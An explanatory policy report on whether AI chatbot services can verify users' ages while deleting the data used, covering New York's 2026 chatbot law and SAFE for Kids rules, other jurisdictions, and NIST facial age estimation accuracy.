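# Can reliable age assurance coexist with strict data minimization for AI services?

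## What do age assurance and data minimization each ask of an AI service?

Age assurance is any method an online service uses to find out a user's age or age range, from a ticked box to a passport check. Data minimization is the privacy law principle that an organization should collect, use and keep no more personal data than its purpose needs. For years, most websites with an age limit only asked visitors to confirm that they were old enough. Legislators have since demanded better evidence, first from pornography sites and social networks and now from companies that run AI chatbots. Some of the laws that require this evidence, including New York's of October 2026, also require the company to delete it after the check.

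Can an AI service reliably tell which of its users are minors if it can keep almost none of the data it collects to find out? If the check requires keeping some data, which data must be kept, by whom, and for how long?

### Why chatbots, and how they differ from adult websites

Much of the pressure for age assurance came from bereaved parents. Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. She asked for "proper age verification" to keep everyone under 18 away from such products. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* recounts her testimony and cites a figure OpenAI published a month later, that about 0.15% of its users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That figure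 covers users of all ages. No official count of teenagers at risk exists, but about two-thirds of teens have used a chatbot, according to the Pew Research Center.

Sexual content was another worry. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) describes a Reuters finding that Meta's internal policies had allowed its chatbot to hold "sensual" conversations with minors, and a market of pornographic chatbots that has grown up outside the large companies. Lawmakers also object to companion features, the design choices that make a chatbot act like a friend or partner. New York's law, for example, bars companion chatbots from posing as a real person with emotions, flattering the child or encouraging secrecy when the user is under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Governor Kathy Hochul attributed the law to "too many tragic incidents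 that should have been stopped" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). By July 2026 twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children.

Garcia wanted minors kept out of companion chatbots, but New York's legislators instead listed things that a companion chatbot may not do with a minor. That choice matters a good deal for what an age check has to achieve. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, distinguishes blocking, where a service turns minors away, from "safer defaults", where minors get a version with different settings. Gambling and pornography sites block minors. The assessment puts AI chatbots, along with social media,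 games and search, mostly under safer defaults.

A chatbot also has no fixed body of content to classify. More than 20 US states require age checks for pornography, and most of those laws apply when a large part of a site's content, typically a third, is pornographic. A chatbot composes each reply on the spot, so Tech Policy Press calls such thresholds meaningless for it. The company running the chatbot has to change how it behaves, either by building a separate product for under-18s or by tightening a single product's filters according to the user's age.

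A service that adapts to users' ages has some advantages. Its users usually have accounts and return for months, so the company can start everyone on the restricted version and lift the restrictions when it has evidence that a user is an adult. Rescorla and colleagues suggest that teenagers may also have less reason to cheat if the restrictions don't spoil the product for them, though they presumably would for a teenager who wants a romantic companion. However, the company already holds sensitive information, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and emotional distress. A passport scan tied to such an account exposes far more than the scan alone, even if the user signed up under a nickname.

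### Four ways to find out an age

In **self-declaration**, the user states an age without any check, for example by ticking a box marked "I am over 18". The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Age assurance systems* (2025), classes a system that relies on self-declaration alone as ineffective for deciding who gets access. A declaration can still be useful when the user claims to be a minor, since few adults have much to gain by claiming to be 15. Some laws let a user who declares to be a minor go straight to the minors' version.

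**Age estimation** means estimating a person's age from a physical trait. Online, that trait is nearly always the face. The user takes a selfie or a short video, and software estimates their age. Anyone with a camera can use this method, but it is less reliable for people close to the age limit.

**Age inference** draws a conclusion about age from some other fact. For example, a person who can authorize credit card payments is probably old enough to have been given a card. ISO/IEC reserve "inference" for conclusions from verified facts such as this and classify the analysis of online behavior as estimation, whereas Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, use "inference" for the analysis of behavior. A wider sense of the term covers both, since each derives age from something other than an age. The behavioral kind matters most for chatbots. An account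 full of questions about ninth-grade algebra suggests a ninth-grader, and Lueks and colleagues think that platforms built on language models probably hold enough data to make such judgments. They also warn that inference tends to improve with more data, which gives a company a reason to collect more and an excuse to keep it.

**Age verification** relies on an official document or record, such as the birth date in a passport. It is the most accurate of the four methods for people who have the right documents, but many minors do not. Germany, for instance, requires an identity document only from the age of 16. A passport also contains a name, a number, a nationality and a photograph, none of which shows whether the holder is 18.

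No single method works for everyone, so services combine several. They commonly estimate age from the user's face first and ask for an identity document only when the estimate leaves doubt.

An age check involves up to four parties. The user wants access, and the service (here, the company behind the chatbot) needs to know whether the user is old enough. Many services hire a checking provider, an outside company that examines the evidence and reports the outcome. Some checks also rely on an issuer, such as a licensing authority or a bank, which vouches for a person's age by signing a digital statement that the person can show elsewhere. One company can fill several of these roles. A service that infers age from its own chat records needs neither a checking provider nor an issuer.

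### Two errors that pull against each other

An age check's false acceptance rate is the share of minors it treats as adults, and its false rejection rate is the share of adults it treats as minors. If minors make up only a few percent of users, a service can classify 97% of its users correctly and still let through a large share of the minors.

Suppose software assigns every face an estimated age, and the service treats as adults all users whose estimate reaches a pass mark *t*. Then:

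- false acceptance rate = P(estimate ≥ *t*, given a true age under 18)
- false rejection rate = P(estimate < *t*, given a true age of 18 or over)

Raising the pass mark *t* can only reduce the probability that a minor gets in, and can only increase the probability that an adult is turned away. Suppose the software estimates a 16-year-old's age as 19 and a 21-year-old's as 22. Both get in with a pass mark of 18, and neither does with a pass mark of 25. A pass mark above the legal limit is called a challenge age, as in shops that ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25. Only a more accurate estimator can lower both probabilities at once.

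Document checks involve a similar tradeoff. Stricter rules about which documents are accepted will stop more borrowed and forged ones, but will also shut out more adults who have no suitable ID. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a system that keeps out every minor without blocking large numbers of adults.

Whether an error repeats also matters. An adult who looks 16 will keep failing the same face check and needs another way to show their age. If the error varies between attempts, a persistent minor may pass after several tries unless someone counts the attempts.

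A false rejection locks an adult out of a gambling site, but on a chatbot it leaves them with the teenagers' version. Adults who want the full version must then prove their age, usually with a document. Each false rejection therefore tends to result in the service collecting a passport scan after the selfie, so an inaccurate first check or a high pass mark reduces privacy as well as convenience.

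### What data minimization requires

The classic statement of data minimization is Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. In practice, two neighboring principles account for much of the restriction. Purpose limitation requires an organization to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them; the organization must also tell people the purpose when it obtains the data, as the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains. Storage limitation bars it from keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires.

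In an age check, data minimization means asking whether the user is over 18 instead of asking for a birth date. Purpose limitation means that a selfie taken for the check is not used in an advertising profile, and storage limitation means that the selfie is deleted once the check is complete. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, recommends in its *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) designs in which a checking provider checks the user's age and the service receives only "over" or "under". The statement describes a "no-log policy", under which nobody keeps a record of the personal data behind a completed check, as a possible safeguard. It also says that checking every user's age before showing content suitable for everyone would fail the test of necessity.

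Data minimization limits what an age check may collect, but it also requires the data to be "adequate", meaning sufficient for the check to work. Collecting data that is insufficient to establish age intrudes on people for no purpose. The European Data Protection Board therefore considers a legally required age check necessary or proportionate only if it is effective. On this reading, a service that takes millions of selfies and still lets most minors through has broken the minimization principle, however fast it deletes the pictures.

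Article 5 also makes the organization responsible for being able to "demonstrate compliance", which is hard to do without any records. The Board wants users to have redress against wrong results and authorities to be able to audit the system. Storage limitation allows personal data to be kept for "no longer than is necessary", so an organization can argue that some records are necessary for these purposes. It could not make that argument under a duty to delete the data as soon as the check has been attempted.

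### One check and the data it leaves behind

Suppose a 22-year-old wants to switch on features that a chatbot company reserves for adults. The service sends her to an age-check provider, whose page opens in her browser or inside the app. The provider asks for a short video of her face. Its software tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, estimates her age and compares the estimate with the minimum needed to pass. If the estimate is too low, the provider may ask for her passport. It then reports the outcome to the service, which records it on her account. The exchange takes perhaps a minute and produces five kinds of data.

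| Kind of data | From a face check | From a passport check | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | The video | The scan of the page, often with a selfie | Checking provider |
| Computed values | Estimated age, score for a live face | Birth date, match between selfie and photo | Checking provider |
| Result | "Over 18: yes" | "Over 18: yes" | Provider, then service |
| Age flag | "Adult", stored with the account | "Adult", stored with the account | Service |
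| Logs | Time, method, number of attempts, outcome | The same | Both |

The provider also learns which service sent her. Lueks and colleagues consider this leak very hard to avoid when the check happens at the moment of access.

Transformer points out that a bouncer who looks at a driver's license does not store it. Online, the raw evidence also has the weakest case for being stored, because it is the most sensitive item in the table and the service can act on the result without it. Rescorla and colleagues note that prompt deletion lowers the risk to users and that a breach does more damage when the provider has kept data longer than the check required. Computed values are less revealing than a video, though a birth date identifies a person far better than "over 18" does. An engineer would also want the computed values when working out why the system had misjudged somebody.

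An age-check result describes a single check, whereas an age flag is a lasting property of an account. Without a flag, the service would have to check the user again and collect new evidence at every visit, which would work against data minimization. ISO/IEC allow a service to store a result for a period that it chooses. An "over 18" flag stays accurate, but a "minor" flag goes out of date when the user turns 18. A service that treats 13-to-15-year-olds differently from 16-year-olds has this problem at more than one age, so it must either store an approximate age or check again at intervals.

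Age assurance and data minimization are hardest to reconcile in logging. ISO/IEC require both provider and service to delete personal data once a result exists, except for a minimum such as anonymized transaction records for billing. They also require the service to keep an audit log of every access it grants, without face images or anything copied from identity documents. The two requirements are compatible as written, but an auditor would find only a time, a method and the word "adult" in such a log, and could not tell from it whether the face in the video had belonged to a 15-year-old.

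## What do the new laws require AI services to check and to delete?

New York's chatbot law requires both checking and deletion. Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars an operator (the company that provides the chatbot) from offering any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to a user in New York unless two conditions hold. The user must not be a "covered minor", defined as a user the operator actually knows to be under 18, and the operator must have used a permitted age assurance method to determine this.

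Besides flirting, the listed features include answers framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, answers implying a professional relationship with the user, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and any use of personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. The law applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A general assistant that remembers last week's conversation about a user's divorce therefore needs an age check, just as a romantic companion chatbot does. The law exempts customer service bots, research and technical tools that cannot respond on other topics, and systems that businesses use internally. A violation can cost up to $25,000, and the attorney general can ask a court to have unlawfully obtained data destroyed, along with any algorithm trained on it.

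### The deletion clause

An operator may use information collected for the age check only to determine the user's age, and must delete it "immediately after an attempt" to do so. The only exception is for data "necessary for compliance with any applicable provisions" of state or federal law or regulation.

The duty to delete begins with an attempted check, so it also covers checks that fail. If a user's selfie is too dark to give a result, the operator still has to delete it. The clause makes no exception for appeals, fraud detection or accuracy testing, so an operator can keep data for those purposes only if another law requires it to.

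What counts as "information collected" for the check is less clear. A selfie and a passport scan obviously do. Chat history probably doesn't, because the company collected it to run the service, even if it later infers the user's age from it. The age flag on the account is harder to classify because the operator produces it rather than collecting it. LaCasse describes the clause as a duty to delete "all user age data", which would seem to include the flag, but the statutory wording is narrower. On LaCasse's reading, the operator would have to check the same adult again at every visit.

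Another phrase in the same section complicates a strict reading. Until detailed rules are in force, the law requires a method that will "reasonably minimize the retention" of age-check information. A company could argue that the legislature expected some records to survive, since deleting everything at once would leave no retention to minimize, though a court might equally treat the two provisions as overlapping safeguards.

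### Where the permitted methods come from

The chatbot law adopts the accuracy standards that New York wrote for social networks instead of setting its own. It permits the methods allowed under article 45 of the state's General Business Law "and its implementing regulations", together with any further rules the attorney general writes for chatbots. Article 45 is the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act of 2024, which restricts personalized feeds and nighttime notifications for minors on social media.

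Those standards, set by the rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, enter into force on January 25, 2027, 24 days after the chatbot law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act implementing rules*. Until then, an interim rule requires a "reasonable" method that guards against circumvention, and it lets an operator accept a user's own statement of age only when the user claims to be a minor. The operator must also offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A passport check could meet the anonymity condition if an outside company did it and told the operator only that the user was an adult.

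The interim rule was added late. An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), already incorporated the SAFE methods and had an identical deletion clause, but it differed from the signed law in several other ways.

| | Earlier print (A10379B) | Signed text (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | "Advanced chatbots" | "Covered AI companions", with nearly the same definition |
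| Responsible parties | Developers, operators and people who control their compliance | Operators and people who control their compliance |
| Exemptions | Customer service; internal use by companies and government agencies | Customer service; internal use by businesses; single-purpose efficiency, research and technical tools |
| Option without government ID | A standing duty to offer one method that did not rely "solely" on ID, or that kept the user anonymous | Part of the interim rule, which requires at least two methods |
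| Self-declaration | No provision | Interim rule: accepted only from users who declare themselves minors |
| Start | 180 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Moving the option without ID into the interim rule has a limited effect, because the SAFE rules contain a similar requirement. It is unclear how long the interim rule lasts, because it applies "to the extent" that the chatbot rules *or* the SAFE rules are not in effect. If it applies only when both sets are missing, it ends on January 25. If one missing set is enough, it continues until the attorney general issues separate rules for chatbots, which the law permits but does not require. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by meeting both standards, which means offering a second method.

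A neighboring privacy law for online platforms, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1540*, also takes effect on January 1. It is worded more carefully, as its fallback applies only when both sets of rules are missing. It bars a platform from offering a built-in AI companion to any user whose age it has not checked, and it switches the companion off for minors unless a parent turns it on. A platform cannot rely on self-declaration even from a user who claims to be a minor. The deletion requirement is weaker, because the attorney general may, but need not, issue rules requiring deletion immediately after an attempt to check age. A platform with a built-in chatbot could be subject to both statutes.

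### The SAFE for Kids numbers

The attorney general published the final SAFE rules on July 28, 2026. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that the rules allow age estimation, age inference and age verification. Each method must meet standards for its results, mainly maximum false acceptance rates, which the rules call false positive rates. The second column of the table below lists these limits, as quoted in Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*.

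The third column shows what the ceilings could mean in practice. Suppose a face estimator is right on average, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and every user is halfway between birthdays (so a 17-year-old is 17.5). The lowest pass mark that meets every ceiling would then be 20.25 years.

| True age | Highest permitted false acceptance | False acceptance in the example |
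|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | close to 0 |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 8% | 6.7% |
| 17 | 15% | 13.6% |

The maximum error rates rise toward age 18, where telling minors from adults is hardest and a mistake probably does the least harm. If a method erred at the maximum rate for each age and checked 1,000 users of each age from 13 to 17, it would let through 280 of the 5,000, including 230 aged 16 or 17.

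In the example, the same pass mark would turn away many young adults: about 76% of 18-year-olds, 31% of 21-year-olds and 18% of 22-year-olds, but fewer than 2% of 25-year-olds. This would not break the rules, which require certifiers to measure the false rejection rate but set no limit on it. A method that treated every adult as a minor would still have a false acceptance rate of zero.

The main criticism in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* is that this omission encourages companies to choose methods that shut out adults. Companies do have a commercial reason to keep adult customers happy, and the rules let users wrongly classed as minors appeal. The institute doubts that these pressures will be enough for every platform, and it recommends a ceiling on both errors. Andy Lulham of Verifymy, which sells age checks based on email addresses, was more favorable,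 telling Biometric Update that the looser limits for 16- and 17-year-olds recognize the need to keep friction low for adults. Those limits do allow a lower pass mark than a flat 1% ceiling would, but they don't guarantee adults any particular result.

The ceilings also leave out inconclusive results and cases in which a user fails or refuses to provide the data. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers gives an inconclusive result and it has no other actual knowledge that the user is a minor. A method could therefore lower its measured error rate by giving inconclusive results in its hardest cases, while some of the minors in those cases were still treated as adults. The rules limit this by requiring certifiers to report how often a method is inconclusive. PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act*, a summary by a company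 that sells age checks and parental consent tools, adds that the presumption holds only if at least one completed method meets a further standard, the "total accuracy minimum".

A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts at circumvention, though the measured rate depends heavily on which tricks the testers try. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a notice written a week before the final rules, this involves conforming to the ISO/IEC standard or an equivalent, meeting the accuracy thresholds, and passing checks that the certified method is the one in use. The requirement also covers methods that companies build for themselves, so a chatbot company that infers age from its conversation logs would need a certificate.

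Chatbot companies may struggle to get a certificate in time. The certifier, which described itself as the only accredited body then offering certification against the relevant standards, advised new applicants to apply within 30 days of the rules' publication and holders of existing certificates within 90. It could not guarantee that later applicants would finish before the rules took effect. The rules were published in the state register on July 29, so the 90 days ended on October 27, the day before Hochul signed the chatbot law. A company that waited for her signature would find it easier to hire a provider with a certified method than to certify its own, but it would then be sending its users to an outside company.

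### What operators may keep under the SAFE rules

PRIVO reports that under the SAFE rules, too, a platform must delete age-check information or strip it of identifying details immediately after its intended use, and may use it only for age assurance or parental consent. The chatbot law is a little stricter because an operator must delete the data after an attempt and cannot de-identify it instead. "Intended use" might also cover an appeal that a user files a few days later, whereas "an attempt" ends once the software returns an answer.

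Alongside deletion, the rules impose a long list of records. Operators must hold test results, reports and certificates for at least ten years, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026), a summary by privacy lawyers. These describe how a method performed, so keeping them need not mean keeping any customer's selfie. For at least five years, operators must also keep records about individual users:

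- that the operator attempted a check on the user
- which method confirmed the user's age status
- the date of the determination
- the resulting status, adult or minor.

Operators must keep monthly counts, for each method, of how many users attempted a check, how many received a result, how many the operator later reclassified from adult to minor, and how many it refused adult status because of circumvention. PRIVO gives a ten-year retention period for usage and outcome records too. Inside Privacy's account is more detailed, so its five-year figure is probably correct.

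For the 22-year-old who wanted the adult version of a chatbot, the video and the estimated age would be deleted, while the date, the method and the word "adult" would be kept until she was 27. Like the audit log in the ISO/IEC standard, these records would not show whether the result was right, so the regulator would have to rely on the certifier's tests for evidence of accuracy. The public will see even less because, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, nobody has to publish the certification reports.

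The SAFE rules explicitly allow these records, but it is unclear whether a chatbot company may keep them. The chatbot law adopts the methods that the SAFE rules permit but doesn't mention the duties those rules place on social media platforms. If the record-keeping duty comes with the methods, it is an "applicable" provision of state law, and the exception in the deletion clause protects the records. Otherwise, to keep them, the company has to argue that the date and outcome of a check are not "information collected" for it. The attorney general could settle this in the chatbot rules and should probably do so early, because a company that guesses wrong will either delete evidence it needs or keep data it has no right to.

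### Is it a universal age check in disguise?

The Business Council, a New York business lobby, opposed the bill, arguing in part that it contradicts itself. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, addresses an earlier version, but the objection applies to clauses that survived. The law defines a "covered minor" as a user the operator *actually knows* is under 18, which suggests that a company without that knowledge has no duty toward the user. Yet the law also requires the company to use an approved method before offering the listed features to anybody. The council concluded that the bill would put standard AI functions behind an "age verification wall" for all users, including adults, and force companies to collect sensitive data about them.

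The council's reading of the text is largely right. The two conditions are joined by "and", so not knowing a user's age is no defense for a company that never checked. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Common Sense Media fact sheet supporting the bill, similarly lists a duty to determine that users are not minors, by "privacy protective" methods. The actual-knowledge wording still protects an operator whose check fails to identify a minor. If a 16-year-old passes an approved check and nothing else reveals her age, the operator doesn't actually know that she is a minor, so it hasn't broken the law by giving her the adult version.

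In the floor debate, colleagues asked the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, how companies would identify minors without government ID. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the session, reports that Bores pointed to the attorney general's rulemaking, the fallback if no rules were ready, and the requirement that at least one method not depend on government ID. Bores also said that companies unable to make chatbots safe for children should not make them available to children. His answer about ID addresses the worry about passports, but not the objection that every user would have to undergo an age check, because checking age with a selfie is still an age check.

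The second answer, which comes closer to a rebuttal, is that the law bans certain features, so a chatbot without them may talk to anyone of any age without a check. An operator can make safer settings the default and check only the users who ask for more. In its *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), the privacy advocacy group EPIC urged the attorney general to treat personalized feeds and nighttime notifications on social media the same way. This would reduce how often companies collect age data, but how much depends on what the restricted version lacks. Few adults may miss a chatbot that claims to be human, but a great many use one that remembers them from day to day. The list of banned features is so long that any full-featured assistant must in practice check all its users, even though the law doesn't formally require it.

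NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, makes a related complaint about the SAFE rules in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, arguing that every user must hand over sensitive identifying information, which then "has to be stored somewhere". That overstates the case. The rules require an alternative to government ID and the prompt deletion or de-identification of the evidence, and they let platforms infer age from data they already hold. But keeping five years of records about each user's age status is still storage, and a stolen list of accounts marked "minor" would be valuable to people who would misuse it.

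### California, the federal government and the UK

California's SB 1119 explicitly lets an operator choose between determining each user's age and giving every user the protections meant for minors, so a company can lawfully avoid collecting age data. Under an older California law, SB 243, duties toward children apply only when an operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor. SB 243 doesn't require operators to check everyone's age, which is why The Business Council cited it as the better model. But a company can limit its duties under that law by not finding out which users are minors.

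California has also put more emphasis on overseeing companies. Levy reports that legislation Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 requires developers to assess the risk their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove it, and submit to an independent audit. An auditor can examine how a chatbot responds to test accounts without seeing any user's passport.

Federal law had created an obstacle to age checks. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a service generally needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, but a service that checks ages has to collect something before it can know that the user is a child. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, issued a policy statement under which it will not pursue companies that collect data for this purpose, provided they meet certain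 conditions. Zero Day Diary (2026), a blog, lists them. The company must:

- use the information only for age verification
- keep it no longer than necessary and delete it promptly afterwards
- share it only with third parties that give written assurances of confidentiality and security
- give parents and children clear notice
- protect the data with reasonable security
- take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to give reasonably accurate results.

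The FTC statement permits age checks but doesn't require them, and it sets no error rate or number of days for keeping data. Its "no longer than necessary" wording would allow a company to keep a selfie through an appeal, but New York's "immediately after an attempt" appears not to. A company in New York cannot rely on the federal wording to keep data longer, because the exception in the state's deletion clause covers data that a law makes it *necessary* to keep, and the FTC only permits retention. The statement, which Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the FTC's Double-Edged Age-Verification Gamble* calls a bridge, lasts until the FTC amends the COPPA Rule or withdraws the statement.

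Congress has not passed a chatbot law that would replace the state rules. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would in its original form have barred minors from AI companions and required chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Megan Garcia asked for this blocking approach, which would leave much less room than New York's law for a restricted version open to everyone.

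The UK requires "highly effective" age assurance for some online content but sets no error rate. Its online safety regulator, Ofcom, is now refining the definition, and Biometric Update expects New York's figures to put pressure on British and European regulators to set their own. British data protection law follows the GDPR's principles, so a British service could try to justify keeping a disputed selfie for a few weeks, while a chatbot operator in New York could keep it only if another law required it to.

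## How accurate is facial age estimation, and for whom does it fail?

Facial age estimation is the easiest of New York's permitted methods to reconcile with a duty of immediate deletion, because the software needs the photo only until it has estimated an age. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that the slowest of 33 algorithms took 1.2 seconds per photo. NIST keeps updating this evaluation, and the figures from it below date from August 2025 unless another date is given. On good photographs, the better algorithms miss a young adult's true age by two to three years on average. That error hardly matters for a 40-year-old but matters a great deal for anyone between about 14 and 25.

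### From a face to a number

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) divides a face check into four stages: finding the face in the picture, testing that it belongs to a live person rather than a printed photo or replayed video, estimating the age, and turning the estimate into a decision, usually with a pass mark.

Developers build the age model by training a neural network on photographs of people whose ages they know. The network estimates the age of the person in each photo, and the training program adjusts the network's internal settings to bring its estimates closer to the true ages. Developers don't specify features such as wrinkles or jawlines, so the network relies on whatever pixel patterns reduce the error, which makes individual mistakes hard to explain.

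Developers train face recognition software on pairs of photos with identity labels, and it compares a new photo with a stored one. An age estimator needs only one photo. Hanaoka and colleagues note that a service can therefore delete the photo once the algorithm has returned an estimate. But a provider could instead keep it and run recognition software on it later.

NIST has also tested a variant that does need a stored picture. Hanaoka (2025) reported in the conference talk *FATE* that supplying an earlier photo of the same person at a known age cut the average error of Idemia's algorithm from 3.0 years to 2.0 and that of Jumio's from 3.3 to 2.5. Keeping data can therefore make estimation more accurate, but a service that knows how old somebody was in a dated photo can calculate their present age and only has to confirm that it is looking at the same person. NIST now asks developers to describe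 a real-world use before they submit software of this kind.

### What NIST tests

NIST runs the algorithms on its own computers, using photographs that developers never see. The four main sets come from government files.

| Photo set | Images | Source | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico | Posed; a few are photos of printed photos |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | Police bookings in the US | Posed, mostly sharp and well lit |
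| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices | Posed, plain background, no eyeglasses |
| Border | 2.7 million | Travelers entering the US | Cheap webcam, head often turned, uneven light |

The application photos ("office photos" from here on) are the most useful for comparing groups of people because they are labeled with sex and country of birth and were taken under nearly uniform conditions. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom is probably more like the border photos.

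Hanaoka and colleagues do not test live sessions, in which a user can move closer to the window and try again. Nor do they measure the effect of disguises, cosmetics or attempts to fool the camera, and Hanaoka's talk adds that a working system usually needs separate software to detect such attacks. The evaluation covers the third stage of a check, under conditions mostly better than a chatbot's users will provide, and does not certify any system.

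### Why the average error is the wrong measure

Vendors usually advertise the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true age regardless of direction. For *N* people with true ages *a* and estimated ages *â*:

mean absolute error = (1/*N*) × Σ |*â* − *a*|

If the software estimates that one 17-year-old is 14 and another is 20, each estimate adds three years to the total absolute error, but only the second teenager could get into an adult service.

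The accuracy of a yes/no age check depends on its false acceptance and false rejection rates at the chosen pass mark. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that the mean error is "not an appropriate metric" for such checks because it does not show how many estimates are far too high.

NIST labels each entry with the developer's name and a number, with higher numbers for newer entries. Dermalog-001 and Yoti-003 both have a mean error of 3.3 years on office photos of people aged 18 to 24. At a pass mark of 25, however, Dermalog-001 accepts 13.4% of 17-year-olds and Yoti-003 accepts 6.7%. A buyer who compared only the mean errors would miss that one product accepts twice as many 17-year-olds as the other.

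### Progress since 2014

NIST has rerun its 2014 test on the same visa photos. In 2014, the best algorithm had a mean error of 4.27 years. The best in the first new round, in May 2024, had an error of 3.08 years, and by August 2025 Regula's had reached 2.58. The improvement varies from face to face, and no newer algorithm came closer to the true age than the 2014 leader on more than 67% of the photos.

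False acceptance has fallen faster. The six algorithms in the first round accepted between 4.7% and 35.3% of 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25, and by August 2025 the lowest rate was 1.9%, from Idemia. In the May 15, 2026 update, Dermalog's newest entry had the lowest rate, 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Dermalog's previous entry had accepted 15.2%. The difference between 1.9% and 1.7% is well within the margin of error, so the best result barely changed in those nine months, but Dermalog caught up.

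In the same update, an algorithm from Entrust had a false rejection rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, respectively the lowest and second-lowest in the evaluation. Biometric Update does not give the pass mark, which makes the figures hard to use, because an algorithm that overestimates everybody's age will reject few adults and admit many minors. According to Rijo, NIST updated its results again on July 29, 2026. In September, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reported that the ranking changes with the weight given to each age, the mix of people, the image resolution and the threshold.

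Sorting teenagers into age bands is harder than separating minors from adults. In October 2024 Yoti had the best results for ages 13 to 16, with a mean error of 1.88 years, but it placed only 57% of these teenagers in the right band. It also let through 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Rijo cites Ofcom's view that far fewer products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell a minor from an adult, and that estimation works less well at younger ages. Hanaoka and colleagues find smaller errors in children than in adults. Both findings can be right, since an error of under two years is small by adult standards but too big for a band two or three years wide. A face estimate is therefore a weak basis for applying different chatbot rules to 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds.

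### Choosing a pass mark

The bell-curve model used earlier for New York's ceilings (unbiased errors, a standard deviation of 2.5 years, a 17-year-old counted as 17.5) also shows what other pass marks would do. In that model, the chance that a person of true age *a* reaches a pass mark *T* is

P(accepted) = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 2.5)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For a 17-year-old and a pass mark of 18, *z* is 0.2 and the chance is 42%. For a pass mark of 25, *z* is 3 and the chance is about 0.1%.

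The table shows false acceptance at each age up to 17 and false rejection from 18. The last two columns give the rates NIST measured on office photos with a pass mark of 25, which Hanaoka and colleagues break down by year of age from 14 to 20.

| True age | Model, mark 18 | Model, mark 20.1 | Model, mark 25 | Regula-000, mark 25 | Yoti-003, mark 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False acceptance** | | | | | |
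| 13 | 3.6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | – | – |
| 14 | 8.1% | 1.3% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 15.9% | 3.3% | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 7.5% | 0.03% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 17 | 42.1% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| **False rejection** | | | | | |
| 18 | 42.1% | 73.9% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| 19 | 27.4% | 59.5% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 84.1% |
| 20 | 15.9% | 43.6% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
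| 21 | 8.1% | 28.8% | 91.9% | – | – |
| 22 | 3.6% | 16.9% | 84.1% | – | – |
| 23 | 1.4% | 8.7% | 72.6% | – | – |
| 24 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 57.9% | – | – |
| 25 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 42.1% | – | – |

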